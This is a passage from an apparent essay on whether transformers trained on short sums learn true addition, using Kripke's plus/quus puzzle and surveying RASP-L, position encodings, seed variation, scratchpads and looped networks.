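Their RASP-Generalization Conjecture is that a transformer trained to near-perfect accuracy is likely to generalize to longer inputs if three conditions hold. A single transformer must be able to give the correct next token at every length. It must be possible to write that computation in RASP-L. And the training data must be varied enough that no shorter RASP-L program fits them but gives wrong answers on other inputs. In a simplified version, transformers tend to learn the shortest RASP-L program that fits the training set, so if that program computes a quus-like function, the network will tend to learn that function.

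Ordinary addition is hard to express in RASP-L. To add 68 + 57, a program first has to match the digits in each column. The 5 is three places after the 6, but in a sum of twenty-digit numbers the matching digits are 21 places apart. A program that works for every length would have to calculate this distance from the length of the numbers, which RASP-L does not allow. The program then has to pass carries from column to column, which the column method does with a loop. Finally, the answer starts with its leading digit, so the program needs the last carry first.

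Two changes of format remove these difficulties. The first puts an index hint, a letter that names the column, in front of each digit. With leading zeros, the question becomes "a0 b6 c8 + a0 b5 c7". To find a digit's partner, the program looks for the same letter earlier in the string and copies the digit after it. Transformers readily learn this operation, known as an induction head, and it needs no arithmetic on positions. The program can now compute the total for each column, which is 15 for c, 11 for b and 0 for a.

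The second change is to write the answer with the units digit first, as "c5 b2 a1". The program then works out each carry from the column it has just finished. That column passes on a carry if its two digits total more than 9, or if they total exactly 9 and the digit just written is 0, since a total of 9 produces a 0 only when a carry has come in. Here columns c and b both total more than 9, so each passes on a carry. The program needs no loop because the network runs it again for each character and can read its earlier output.

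With hints but the usual digit order, addition can still be written as a RASP-L program, but the program has to search to the right for the first column that does not total 9 and check whether that column produces a carry. In the programs Zhou and colleagues print, computing the carry takes three lines with the units first and ten in the usual order.

The experiments followed the same pattern. With hints and the units first, most networks trained on numbers of more than 40 digits correctly added 50-digit numbers whose carries ran the full length of the sum. With hints and the usual order, networks handled random 50-digit sums but failed when a carry ran further than any in training. When Zhou and colleagues trained networks on an even mix of short and long carries, the usual order worked on long carries too. This result explains the earlier failure, since random sums rarely contain long carries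 and a shorter program that handles only short ones fits them almost perfectly.

### A test on tasks that nobody picked

Zhou and colleagues chose their tasks by hand, so the tasks may have happened to favor the conjecture. Cheng (2025) instead generated tasks automatically for *Beyond Memorization*, a master's thesis at the University of Washington, by combining RASP-L operations. When several programs gave the same outputs, Cheng kept only the shortest. This produced 1,382 tasks on strings of 0s and 1s, and Cheng trained six-layer transformers on 137 of them. The networks were almost perfect on short strings but got nearly 0% of longer ones right. Cheng concludes that the results do not support the conjecture.

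Part of the failure was in stopping at the right length. One of Zhou and colleagues' tasks is to name the most frequent symbol in a string. On strings of 91 to 100 symbols, Cheng's network got 92% right when it had to give the symbol once, but none right when it had to repeat the symbol as many times as there were symbols in the input. Forcing the repeated answer to the correct length raised the score to 90%, but forcing the length did not fix the failures on most of the other tasks.

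The test is less damaging to the conjecture than it looks, because it doesn't match the conjecture's conditions. The conjecture requires a short program for predicting each next token, whereas Cheng's programs turn a whole input into a whole output, and a network that writes the output one symbol at a time may need a longer program. The operations listed in the thesis also let programs do arithmetic on positions and collect values from later positions, both of which RASP-L forbids. Cheng also gives the training lengths as 21 to 30 symbols in one place but treats strings of that length as new in another. The results do show that a short program of roughly this kind is not enough, but they don't show whether the conjecture fails when its own conditions hold.

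### What the theorems cover

Zhou and colleagues admit that their conjecture is not fully formal, and that finding the shortest program for a training set is probably intractable. *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) replaces the conjecture with a theorem about an idealized learner. For each n, this learner considers transformers that can take in n tokens and work the same way wherever in the context the task begins. It keeps those that match the target function f on every input of up to n/2 tokens. From these it picks one, Tₙ, whose complexity score is within 1/n of the lowest possible. The score adds up quantities such as the number of layers, the numerical precision, the size of the weights, and the strength of any attention that depends on position alone.

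The theorem also uses a mathematical object called a Limit Transformer, which has finite precision but an unlimited context. Its attention can include an extra term that depends on the positions of two tokens. A Limit Transformer is periodic if its position vectors repeat at a fixed interval. It is local if the extra term depends only on the distance between the tokens and is zero beyond some fixed distance. For any function f from strings to next-token scores, the theorem says that these two statements are equivalent:

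1. Some periodic and local Limit Transformer computes f.
2. When the learner is applied to f, the complexity scores of T₁, T₂, T₃, … stay below some fixed bound, and there is a number N₀ such that, for every m > N₀, Tₘ matches f on all inputs of up to m tokens.

This guarantee does not cover addition. Huang and colleagues prove that no periodic and local Limit Transformer can add n-digit numbers, because the first half of an input of length N can pass only about log N bits of information to the second half. Adding 0 to an n-digit number means copying it out, which takes about 3.3n bits. The theorem also does not cover index hints for numbers of every length, since it assumes a finite set of tokens and longer numbers need more hint letters. The impossibility proof implies that the learner's solutions must grow more complex without limit as the numbers get longer, but it does not show that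 transformers must fail at addition. Huang and colleagues note that the learner might still succeed on some functions outside the guarantee.

The theorem gives no value for N₀, so we cannot work out from it how long the training examples must be. Chen, Ma and Li (2025), in *Non-Asymptotic Length Generalization*, calculate such lengths for a learner that always returns the simplest hypothesis that fits, given a way of writing hypotheses down and a measure of their complexity. One result is for finite automata, which read a string one symbol at a time and have a fixed number of internal states. If an automaton with c states can compute the right function, examples of up to 2c − 2 symbols are enough.

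An automaton can check a finished sum column by column, starting from the units, with only three states: no carry, carry, and mistake found. Chen and colleagues state their result for strings of 0s and 1s, but the same bound holds when each symbol is a whole column. For three states (c = 3), the bound is four columns. A learner that prefers fewer states, and has seen every correct and incorrect sum of up to four columns, will therefore check sums of any length correctly. It will reject an automaton that drops carries after the tenth column, because that automaton needs extra states to keep track of the column. So a finite set of examples can lead to plus, provided that the learner has the right preference and someone has already lined up the columns.

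Chen and colleagues use C-RASP for functions closer to what transformers compute. C-RASP is a formally defined relative of RASP-L that moves information between positions only by counting. The paper's bounds cover some yes-or-no functions that have one- and two-layer programs, but not addition.

In *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers*, Henry, Rizvi-Martel and Hahn (2026) prove that two transformers of known size, with fixed precision and no position encodings, agree on all strings if they agree on every string up to a certain length. Among such networks, no quus-like rival can match the target up to that length and differ from it on longer strings. Limiting what the learner can compute therefore rules out rivals that more examples alone could not. But the limits are severe, since these networks cannot even decide whether a string of any length contains more 1s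 than 0s. The constants in the bound are also too large to give realistic lengths for training. Henry and colleagues also ran experiments, none of them on addition, in which longer training strings often helped much more than a larger number of short ones.

A learner's bias may also come from how many settings of the weights produce each function. Zhu and Chiang (2026), in *Exact-Solution Volume and Length Generalization in Transformers*, measure the fraction of settings, within a bounded region, that solve a task on every input of length n. In single-layer networks, this fraction does not shrink towards zero as n grows if the task is to return the first symbol of a string, but it shrinks in proportion to 1/n³ if the task is to return the symbol at a requested place. At ten times the training length, networks scored 100% on the first task and 60% on the second, where guessing would give 50%.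 A redesign that slowed the shrinkage to 1/n raised the second score to 85%. Zhu and Chiang did not study addition, but addition without hints also depends on finding the digit at a particular place.

These theories sometimes make different predictions. Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson (2026), in *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test*, compared seven of them with experiments. Theories that model a transformer as a shallow circuit classify binary addition as easy, while C-RASP classifies it as hard. The researchers tried 27 combinations of network size and position encoding, and none added reliably at up to eight times the training length. C-RASP correctly predicted length generalization on 13 of 16 tasks, more than any other theory, but it may have been right about addition for the wrong reason. Even within the training lengths, accuracy varied widely between random seeds and improved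 with more data, which suggests that the networks could represent addition but had trouble learning it. Altabaa and colleagues also say that no current theory explains how position encodings bias what a network learns. The claim that bias decides which function is learned is therefore well supported, but nobody can yet derive from a network's design which function it will learn.

### Simplest in which language?

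Suppose a network trains on numbers below 100, padded to three digits, and has a fixed place for each digit of the question and of a four-digit answer. Three functions that fit its training data are plus, Kripke's quus with the threshold moved from 57 to 100, and a function that adds only the last two digits of each number. The table describes each function in three languages. The second language has a separate rule for each place in the answer, and all three functions fill the units and tens by the column method unless the table says otherwise. The third language has a column step and an instruction to repeat it.

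| Function | Ordinary arithmetic | A rule for each place | A repeatable column step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plus | x + y | Hundreds: add both digits and the carry. Thousands: write the carry. | Repeat until the digits run out. |
| Quus, threshold 100 | x + y if both are below 100, otherwise 5 | Hundreds: write the carry. Thousands: write 0. But if either number has a nonzero hundreds digit, write 0005. | Repeat until the digits run out, then replace the answer with 5 if either number is 100 or more. |
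| Last two digits only | (x mod 100) + (y mod 100) | Hundreds: write the carry. Thousands: write 0. | Repeat twice, write the carry and stop. |

Plus has the shortest description in ordinary arithmetic and in the language with repetition. In the language with a rule for each place, the last-two-digits function has the shortest description, because it never uses the hundreds digits of the numbers being added. Quus has a longer description than either function in that language, because even its rule for the units place has to check the hundreds digits. This ordering matches the results of Xu and colleagues, whose networks dropped digits and did not switch to a constant answer. In an invented language with a single symbol for quus, however, no function would have a shorter description than quus.

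The choice of programming language can change whether plus or a particular rival has the shorter program, although the effect is limited if the languages are general-purpose. In any two such languages, the lengths of the shortest programs for a function differ by at most a fixed amount, the length of a translator from one language to the other. That amount can easily exceed the difference in program length between plus and the rival. The limit doesn't apply to a language with a separate rule for each place, which is not general-purpose because no finite list of such rules covers numbers of every length.

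Zhou and colleagues prove that the simplest function that fits the training data in their 20-bit task always ignores bits that never varied, if complexity is measured by the degree of the polynomial that expresses the function. Xu and colleagues' networks did this with digits, but the transformer did the opposite with the last five bits. In RASP-L, a one-line program can search all 20 bits for a 0. Experiments are needed to find out which measure of complexity predicts a network's behaviour.

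### Natural functions and what was meant

The philosopher David Lewis thought that one language of description has a special status. In *New Work for a Theory of Universals* (1983), he argued that some properties are more natural than others, meaning that the things that share them really resemble one another. Electric charge is highly natural, while grue is not. Adding is less natural than charge, but quadding is "worse by a disjunction" because it means doing one thing in some cases and something else in the rest. Lewis concluded that quadding is less eligible than adding as something to intend. He allowed that a person could still intend to quadd, but she would have to go out of her way to do so.

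Kripke had already rejected an appeal to simplicity. He set aside the worry that a Martian might find quus simpler than plus, and raised a more basic problem. We can use simplicity to choose between two hypotheses once we understand them, but not to work out what they mean.

Lewis's proposal avoids this objection because he treats the greater naturalness of adding as part of what makes it true that someone meant plus, not as evidence that they did. This requires a large assumption about the world, that some ways of grouping sums are objectively better than others, whatever language anyone uses. His argument against quus is also less decisive against the functions that networks actually learn. Adding the last two digits involves no disjunction, since the formula is the same for every pair of numbers. Lewis could still say that this function is less natural than plus because it adds a step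 that discards digits, but the difference in naturalness is smaller than between quus and plus.

Even on Lewis's account, naturalness alone does not determine the right interpretation, which must also fit what the person does. It is therefore unclear whether the network that answers 1,054 computes plus. Plus and the function that drops leading digits both fit its answers in the training range, so naturalness could decide between them. If the network's answers to longer numbers also count as part of what it does, the naturalness of plus would have to outweigh all of those answers. Lewis was also writing about people's intentions, and a small adding network may not have any.

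A learner's own bias could take the place of naturalness, so that the correct reading is whichever function is simplest for that learner. This would work for people if their bias favours plus, and it would not require one privileged language. But it would also make 1,054 the correct answer for the network, so an account based on biases would have the same error problem as one based on dispositions.

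A bias explains why a learner went on in one way rather than another, but it explains mistakes just as well as correct answers. The pupil who never resets the carry also has some tendency that led from the teacher's examples to the wrong procedure, and that tendency does not make the answers right. Similarly, index hints changed which function the networks of Zhou and colleagues learned, but the correct sums stayed the same.

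## Do position encodings uncover a learned rule or supply one?

Index hints add letters to the sum, but a position encoding can mark which digits share a column without changing the text. Networks with such encodings have added numbers several times longer than any in training. If a network has already learned the rule and only loses track of the digits, a better encoding uncovers what it learned. But if the encoding marks which digits belong together, its designer has supplied part of the rule.

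### What each encoding tells the network

The earlier sum, 68 + 57, becomes "86+75=521" when both numbers and the answer are written units first. After writing the 5, the network must write the tens digit of the answer, 2. For this it needs the two tens digits, 6 and 5, and any carry from the units column. The table shows what information four encodings provide about the characters so far.

| Encoding | 8 | 6 | + | 7 | 5 | = | 5 |
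|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| Relative position (steps back from the last character) | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Randomized position (one possible draw) | 3 | 11 | 12 | 20 | 31 | 34 | 47 |
| Column label | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 |

When two two-digit numbers are written with their digits reversed, the tens digits stand at absolute positions 2 and 5. In 468 + 257, written "864+752=527", they stand at positions 2 and 6. The network has to learn separately for each length which positions hold matching digits, and longer strings also contain positions that never occurred in training.

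With relative positions, the tens digits are 5 and 2 steps back. The same steps lead to the right digits in every column of a two-digit sum, so the network can use one lookup for all of them. But in a three-digit sum, the steps become 7 and 3. Relative positions help most when the distance never changes. In *Relative Positions Generalize, Absolute Positions Memorize* (2026), small transformers learned to copy the token three positions back in strings of up to 16 tokens. The one with a rotary encoding, which makes attention depend on the distance between tokens, scored 100% on strings of 48 tokens. The one with learned absolute positions scored 37%, because it was accurate only at positions that appeared in training.

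A network can also do without any position encoding. In the usual design, each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, which reveals some information about order. If a token spreads its attention evenly over everything so far, a marker at the start of the string gets a third of the attention at the third token and a tenth at the tenth. In *The Impact of Positional Encoding on Length Generalization in Transformers*, Kazemnejad, Padhi and colleagues (2023) prove that the first layer can recover absolute positions and that later layers can turn them into relative ones. A single layer is not enough for addition. In *Position Coupling*, Cho, Cha and colleagues (2024) prove that a one-layer network without position encodings must begin its answers to "86+75=" and "68+57=" with the same digit, because the two strings contain the same characters and end with the same one. With answers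 written ones digit first, the correct first digits are 1 and 5. They calculate that such a network can get at most 6.2% of three-digit sums right.

Randomized positions address the problem that long strings have positions that never occurred in training. For each training string, the program draws increasing numbers from a range larger than any test string will need and uses them as position labels. The labels in a long test string will then have occurred in training, but they give only the order of the characters. The gap between the 6 and its partner is 20 in the table, but it changes with every draw.

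Column labels restart the count at each number, so the tens digits of both numbers and of the answer all have the label 2. The row in the table follows the Abacus embeddings in *Transformers Can Do Arithmetic with the Right Embeddings* (McLeish, Bansal and colleagues, 2024). During training the count starts from a random number between 1 and 100, so all the units digits might have the label 37 and all the tens digits 38. In testing it starts from 1. The position coupling of Cho and colleagues works in much the same way, but the plus and equals signs have slightly different labels and the two numbers are in their usual order.

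### What is left to learn

A column label contains no arithmetic. The network still has to learn from the training sums that 8 + 7 is 15, that the 1 goes to the next column, and that it must be added to 6 + 5. Cho and colleagues found that one part of a trained one-layer network attended to the two digits in the current column. Another part attended to three digits in the column before it, the two being added and the one just written in the answer. In our sum these are 8, 7 and 5, which are enough to determine whether there is a carry. The designers had not programmed the network to attend to those digits. Cho and colleagues also prove that a one-layer network with column labels can, given the right weights, add extremely long numbers. By their formula, vectors of 37 values are enough for 1,022-digit numbers.

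Besides matching up the columns, the labels push the network to treat them all alike, because the count starts at random. Label 37 belongs to the units in one training sum and to the hundreds in another, so a network that learned a separate function for each label, like the carry flag that Shintani found at the hundreds place, would do badly in training. The column method consists of a small step and an instruction to repeat it in every column. The labels supply much of that instruction, and the network learns the step, including the carry, from the sums.

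### How far the networks got

In 2023, Kazemnejad and colleagues compared four position encodings with no encoding on ten tasks. They trained networks on problems up to length 20 and tested them up to length 40. Networks without an encoding ranked best overall, while absolute and rotary encodings did poorly. But on addition the gain was only one digit, from eight to nine, according to *Universal Length Generalization with Turing Programs* (2024).

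In *Transformers Can Achieve Length Generalization But Not Robustly*, Zhou, Alon and colleagues (2024) got much further by combining numbers written with the units digit first, index hints, randomized positions, and FIRE, a relative encoding that learns how attention should vary with distance. The next table compares their result with those for column labels.

| Method | Longest numbers in training | Longer numbers tested | Exact match | Runs behind the figure |
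|---|---|---|---|---|
| FIRE, randomized positions and index hints | 40 digits | 100 digits | over 98% | best of 10 |
| Abacus embeddings | 20 digits | 100 digits | up to 99% | mean of 3 |
| Position coupling | 30 digits | 200 digits | over 95% | median of 8 |

The 99% accuracy with Abacus embeddings depended partly on changes to the network. An ordinary transformer with these embeddings averaged 92.9% accuracy on sums outside the training range with numbers of up to 100 digits. With position coupling, networks trained on numbers of up to 10 digits stayed above 95% accuracy up to 70 digits, and training on up to 20 digits extended this to 135 digits.

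In *Explicitly Encoding Structural Symmetry is Key to Length Generalization in Arithmetic Tasks* (2024), Sabbaghi, Pappas and colleagues used relative positions and padded every number to a fixed width, so that matching digits were always the same distance apart. They trained the network on numbers of up to five digits and tested it on numbers of up to 50. Accuracy fluctuated a lot during training, but the best saved version's accuracy declined only gradually with length until it fell abruptly at 50 digits. The researchers attribute this drop to the missing padding, since every training sum had some padding between the two numbers and 50-digit numbers left no room for any.

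Abacus embeddings have a boundary too. If the count starts no higher than 100 and the training answers have at most 21 digits, no label above 120 occurs in training. McLeish and colleagues report success on numbers of up to 120 digits. A larger range of starting numbers would move the boundary, but any network with a fixed set of labels will have one.

Column labels don't help every network this much. They helped Qwen3-0.6B less in the test by Barman and colleagues. Encodings designed for arithmetic did no better than the simple one in the very small networks that Shintani trained.

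There is also a problem with how some of these figures were obtained. Cho and colleagues saved several versions of each network during training and kept the one with the lowest loss on 200-digit sums. Sabbaghi and colleagues also used longer sums to choose a version, and Zhou, Alon and colleagues reported the best of ten runs. The researchers did not adjust any weights on longer sums, but the correct answers to those sums still helped to pick the function. If we asked several people for 68 + 57 and kept one who said 125, we could not then cite her answer as evidence that small sums had taught her plus.

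### Familiar positions are not enough

In an experiment by Sabbaghi and colleagues, making every position familiar was not enough to uncover the rule, which suggests that unfamiliar positions were not the only obstacle. With absolute positions alone, accuracy had dropped sharply between five and six digits. The researchers then added zeros to the end of both numbers, turning a sum such as 68 + 57 into 6,800,000 + 5,700,000, so that nonzero digits appeared in every place during training. The network learned these shifted sums with accuracy above 99.9%, but it still failed on ordinary ten-digit sums. Most of the errors were in the units digit, even though the network could add single-digit numbers.

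The shifted sums explain this odd mistake. The original numbers had at most five digits, so any training number with a nonzero digit in the tenth place ended in at least five zeros. A network could use the high digits to predict that the units digit would be 0, and the researchers think it learned a false connection of this kind. The extra training data made the positions familiar, but it also fitted a new quus-like function. Cho and colleagues likewise found that starting absolute positions from a random number, which trains all the position vectors, did not enable networks to add much longer numbers.

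*Position Encoding with Random Float Sampling Enhances Length Generalization of Transformers* (Shimizu, Taniguchi and Matsuo, 2026) supports the same point on other tasks. It replaces whole-number positions with random decimals. In training, a string of n tokens gets n random numbers between 0 and 1, in increasing order. In testing, the numbers are evenly spaced over the same range, so the tokens of a longer string are closer together and never need a number outside it. Accuracy on copying stayed at about 80% for strings twice as long as those in training. Addition was also among the six tasks, but the paper highlights gains in copying, reversing and sorting. Addition requires matching digits by column as well as tracking the order of the tokens, which is nearly all that copying requires.

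*Distance generalization in transformers* (Nevermann and Gros, 2026) tested unfamiliar distances separately from unfamiliar positions. It kept the context at 256 tokens and trained networks to copy ten tokens after a delay of 15 to 25 tokens. Accuracy fell when only the delay changed, even though no position was new. Networks without a position encoding did best, and those with rotary encodings did worst. Longer sums involve both new positions and new distances, because the matching digits also move further apart.

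Even when an encoding helps a network find the right digits, the network may learn only part of the carry rule. The network that Sabbaghi and colleagues trained with relative positions produces all the digits of the answer at once, so it cannot use the digit it has just written to tell whether a carry came in, and has to look back through the columns instead. It was accurate on long runs of carries if each column produced its own carry, as in 777 + 666. It was much less accurate on columns that total nine and only pass a carry along, as in 445 + 555, when the run was longer than those in training. Training on more sums with runs of up to five columns improved accuracy on longer runs. Zhou, Alon and colleagues, whose networks wrote the answer one digit at a time from the units, found errors about as often with carries as without. So even when a network can line up the columns, how well it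 extends the carry also depends on the order in which it writes the digits.

### Same sums, same design, different functions

Zhou, Alon and colleagues trained ten networks of the same design on the same sums in the same order, varying only the random starting weights. All ten fitted the training data almost perfectly and got every test sum right within the training range of 40 digits. On longer numbers, according to McLeish and colleagues' summary, some were nearly perfect at 100 digits, while others scored 0% at 90 digits.

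The order of the training sums also mattered. Zhou, Alon and colleagues combined three sets of starting weights with five orders, and networks with the same starting weights could differ widely in accuracy on long numbers. At least one set of starting weights did well with all five orders. Accuracy on longer numbers also rose and fell during training, while accuracy within the training range stayed near perfect. Making the network about ten times larger did not noticeably reduce the variation, and standard ways of restraining the weights reduced it only slightly.

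Some of this spread may come from slips, since even rare mistakes in single digits spoil many 100-digit answers. Apart from two runs with almost no correct answers, over 90% of the wrong answers had a single wrong digit. A run that scores 50% could therefore be adding, just less reliably than one that scores 98%.

A larger experiment makes it hard to explain all the variation this way. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained 200 networks of each size on sums of up to 35 digits, with index hints and answers written units first, and tested them on 40-digit sums. One-layer networks were perfectly accurate within the training range but failed on the longer sums. At many larger sizes, the networks fell into a high-accuracy cluster and a low-accuracy cluster, and bigger networks were more likely to land in the high one. The clusters remained when the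 researchers replaced exact match with a continuous measure of error, so strict marking alone doesn't explain them. *Extrapolation by Association* (2025) reports similar variation among five networks that differed only in their starting weights. Their training covered full addition on up to 16 digits and simpler parts of it on up to 32, and their accuracy on full sums of 17 to 32 digits varied widely.

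We know from the low cluster that those networks do not add 40-digit numbers, but not what they compute instead. It is easier to identify the rule a network has learned in an English grammar task. Zhao and colleagues trained small transformers to turn statements into questions, such as "My unicorn does move" into "Does my unicorn move?" The training questions fitted both the correct rule, which depends on sentence structure, and a simpler rule based on word order. On test sentences where the rules disagree, a network that follows the correct rule scores 100% and one that follows the word-order rule scores 0%. Of 80 six-layer networks trained on the same data, most scored 100% and some scored 0%, so the networks had learned different rules from the same examples.

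This is direct evidence that the data and the design together don't determine which function a network learns. If they did, networks that shared both would agree on longer numbers. The previous count of functions that fit a training set showed only that rivals to plus are logically possible, not that training ever reaches them. Here training did reach different functions when only the random seed differed. A design's inductive bias is therefore better described as making some functions more probable than others. The seed, which has nothing to do with addition, settles which one a particular network learns, so the sums two such networks practised can't explain why one adds 100-digit numbers and the other doesn't.

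The variation also shows that column labels do not supply the whole rule, since all ten networks whose results diverged had index hints that showed which digits go together. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, suggested that a stronger bias may still reduce the variation. They had trained 100 copies of a language model on the same data. The copies scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on ordinary test sentences but between 0% and 66.2% on sentences that swapped subject and object. The results for Abacus embeddings fit the suggestion, since McLeish and colleagues found their runs consistent enough to report averages.

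### Repairing a network without retraining it

For every result in the table of long sums, the researchers trained a new network with the new encoding from the start, rather than adding the encoding to a network that had failed. This counts heavily against the claim that the encoding uncovered a rule the failed network had already learned. The new network learned a different function from the same kind of sums, so its success is no evidence that the old one had the rule all along.

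Cho and colleagues' description of their own method supports the claim that the designer supplied part of the rule. They say that they aim to instill the known structure of a task, and that their method needs a structure that someone can state in advance. For simple lookups, such as attending to the previous token, *A Positional Realizability Theory of Length Generalization in Single-Head Attention* (2026) calculates a score from the encoding and the task, without training any transformer, and proves that a score of 1 guarantees exact length generalization. If we can predict success at finding the right token before any training, the encoding is mostly responsible for that success. But finding the right digits is only part of addition, and no encoding in these experiments contained the carry.

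How much a designer has to supply also depends on the type of network. Wei (2026), in *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication*, laid out binary multiplication on a grid in which every step involves only neighbouring cells. A network with 321 weights, which applies one local rule repeatedly, learned from numbers of up to 6 bits and then multiplied 4,096-bit numbers without error. Even when given the same grid, transformers learned each single step perfectly but failed on longer numbers when they had to repeat it.

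Some evidence suggests that position encodings uncover a learned rule, at least for adding digits within a column. Zhou, Alon and colleagues examined networks trained on 10-digit sums without index hints and found that errors on 11-digit sums often came from adding digits next to the correct ones. Such a network seems to have learned to add two digits but to have picked the wrong pair.

*From Interpolation to Extrapolation* (Duan, Shi and Xu, 2023) came closest to testing this. An ordinary transformer, trained mostly on six-digit numbers, got 100% of six-digit sums right and none with ten digits. A rotary encoding gave the same scores, so relative positions do not guarantee correct addition at every length, as Xu and colleagues had predicted. Duan's team then recorded where the ordinary network directed its attention on short sums. With each new digit of the answer, its attention moved one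 digit along each number, so the pattern formed straight lines. The team extended those lines to longer sums and trained a second network on the same short sums, using the extended pattern to steer its attention. The second network scored 99.8% on 60-digit sums.

The information about columns came from the first network's behaviour, which suggests that it had learned more of the method than its score of 0% indicated. But the researchers chose to extend the pattern in straight lines, which is close to supplying the instruction to repeat the step. They also retrained, though for at most a tenth of the original training time. We therefore cannot tell whether the first network's column step would have worked on longer sums.

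A decisive experiment would skip the second round of training. Researchers would train a network on short sums, freeze all its weights, and change only where it attends on longer sums, for example by adding the extended attention pattern of Duan and colleagues to the original network. The test sums would include long runs of columns that total nine. If the frozen network then added correctly, it must already have learned the column step and the carry, because the change in attention supplies neither. As a check, the researchers could shift its attention by one column for one of the numbers. A network that has learned the step should then give the correct sum of the misaligned numbers.

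A failure would be harder to interpret, because the later layers might depend on details of the original attention that the repair had disturbed. A success would confirm only part of the uncovering view. It would show that the network had learned what to do in a column, but the people who extended the pattern would still have supplied the instruction to repeat it in every further column.

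## Do scratchpads and repeated steps teach the rule?

In column addition, a person repeats one small step until the digits run out. A network can repeat a step by writing out intermediate results and reading them back, or by running its layers repeatedly before it answers. Networks that do either can often add longer numbers than networks that do neither. They may have learned the rule, or they may compute another quus-like function that differs from addition only on even longer numbers.

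### One sum written out

Kazemnejad and colleagues, whose comparison of position encodings also covered scratchpads, used a format with five parts to each step: the digits to add, the calculation, the digit to write, the new carry, and what remains of the two numbers. For 445 + 555, such a scratchpad would contain this information:

| Step | Numbers left | Last digits plus carry | Write | New carry |
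|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 445 and 555 | 5 + 5 + 0 = 10 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 44 and 55 | 4 + 5 + 1 = 10 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 4 and 5 | 4 + 5 + 1 = 10 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | none | 1 | 1 | stop |

With the scratchpad, the network no longer has to compute the carries before it writes its first digit, because each step depends only on the step before it. Steps 2 and 3 use the same case of the column step, and a hundred-digit sum would have more steps but no new cases.

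Besides looking up the right case, the network has to pick out the last digits and copy the rest without losing or repeating any. Adding two n-digit numbers this way requires copying n(n − 1) digits in all, or 90 for ten-digit numbers and 9,900 for hundred-digit ones. A shorter format can leave out the remaining numbers, but then the network has to count columns to find its place in the original sum. The network also has to stop at the right step. In the example, stopping one step early gives the answer 000. At new lengths, the network can make mistakes in finding digits, counting or stopping, even if it knows all 200 cases of the column step.

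### When scratchpads helped

In 2021, Maxwell Nye and colleagues proposed scratchpads for language models in *Show Your Work*, and found that the scratchpads helped even small transformers with longer inputs. In 2022, Cem Anil and colleagues used a scratchpad for parity, the task of working out whether a string contains an odd number of 1s. It records the answer so far after each bit, so 0101 gives 0110.

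Later results were less encouraging. Kazemnejad and colleagues tried scratchpads on six mathematical and reasoning tasks, but they helped with longer inputs only on addition. Results also depended on which of the five parts each step included, and a scratchpad did not make up for a poor position encoding. Ibrahimli, Wermter and Lee (2026), in *Adaptive Recurrence as Algorithmic Time for Length Generalization in Addition*, report that scratchpads helped the networks in *Teaching Arithmetic to Small Transformers* learn sums of the training lengths, but that networks trained on numbers of up to seven digits still failed on eight.

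Cho, Cha and colleagues, who also developed position coupling, then combined scratchpads with column labels in *Arithmetic Transformers Can Length-Generalize in Both Operand Length and Count* (2024). They trained networks to add a whole list of numbers and write a running total after each. For 57 + 48 + 96, the totals are 0, 57, 105 and 201, which the network writes units first as 000, 750, 501 and 102. Every digit has one label for its column and another for its number's place in the list. The running totals let the network add only two numbers at a time, instead of having to use a digit from every number in the list at once.

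The training lists had up to ten numbers of up to ten digits. Without a scratchpad, networks got almost nothing right beyond those sizes. With a scratchpad but no shared labels, they failed completely by 13 numbers of 13 digits. With both, the best design had a median exact-match score of at least 90% over several runs on every size up to 30 numbers of 30 digits. The largest of these problems take 1,023 tokens, and one wrong token makes the answer wrong. If errors are independent, a score of 90% on these problems means the network gets about 99.99% of tokens right.

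The scratchpad was the same with and without the shared labels, so the networks that lacked the labels probably failed at finding the right digits rather than at adding them.

Multiplication needed a longer scratchpad and a third label. For 37 × 925, the network first writes the products of 37 with each digit of 925, which are 185, 74 and 333. It then shifts these into place and adds them one at a time, giving running totals of 185, 925 and 34,225. Networks trained on numbers of up to ten digits could multiply a 20-digit number by a 15-digit one, with a median accuracy of at least 78.55%. Without the scratchpad, they could not learn to multiply even at the lengths they were trained on.

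Cho and colleagues acknowledge that their method works only for tasks whose structure someone can write out in advance. Their networks learned to carry out a procedure two or three times further than in training, but people had already worked out how to break multiplication down into single-digit products and shifted sums. The networks did not discover this themselves.

### Learning from its own answers

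In *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges* (2025), Lee, Schwarzschild and colleagues trained an ordinary transformer to add numbers of up to 100 digits without column labels or a scratchpad. They started with two million correct sums of numbers up to 16 digits long, written with the units digit first. The network then answered 50,000 sums with 17-digit numbers, and they trained it further on those answers without checking them. They repeated this with numbers one digit longer each time, and accuracy stayed near perfect up to 100 digits.

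In Kripke's story, a person's past answers are the evidence for what she means. The network's past answers also shape what it does next. If it had dropped a carry in most 17-digit sums, the next round of training would have taught it to keep dropping carries. The network must therefore have extended addition correctly by one digit at nearly every round, although it had seen no correct answers past 16 digits.

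This is better evidence of a bias towards plus than of a rule that covers every length. By the end, the training range had grown to about 100 digits, so the network no longer had to go far beyond it. The method is also fragile. In multiplication, errors built up from round to round until training failed, unless Lee and colleagues filtered the answers by length or by majority vote. A majority vote needs no outside source of correct answers, but it cannot remove an error that most of the votes share.

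### Repeating layers and learning to stop

A looped transformer repeats a step without writing anything down. It passes the input through its layers, then passes the result through the same layers again, and so on. Because the weights are the same in every loop, a network that has learned the column step could in principle add longer numbers just by looping more. Fan, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Looped Transformers for Length Generalization*, showed that an adjustable number of loops greatly improves length generalization on tasks that can be solved by repeating a single RASP-L operation.

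Something has to decide when the loops end. One way is to have the network compute a probability λₙ of stopping after loop n, given that it has not stopped before. The overall probability of stopping after loop n is then:

P(n) = λₙ × (1 − λ₁) × (1 − λ₂) × … × (1 − λₙ₋₁)

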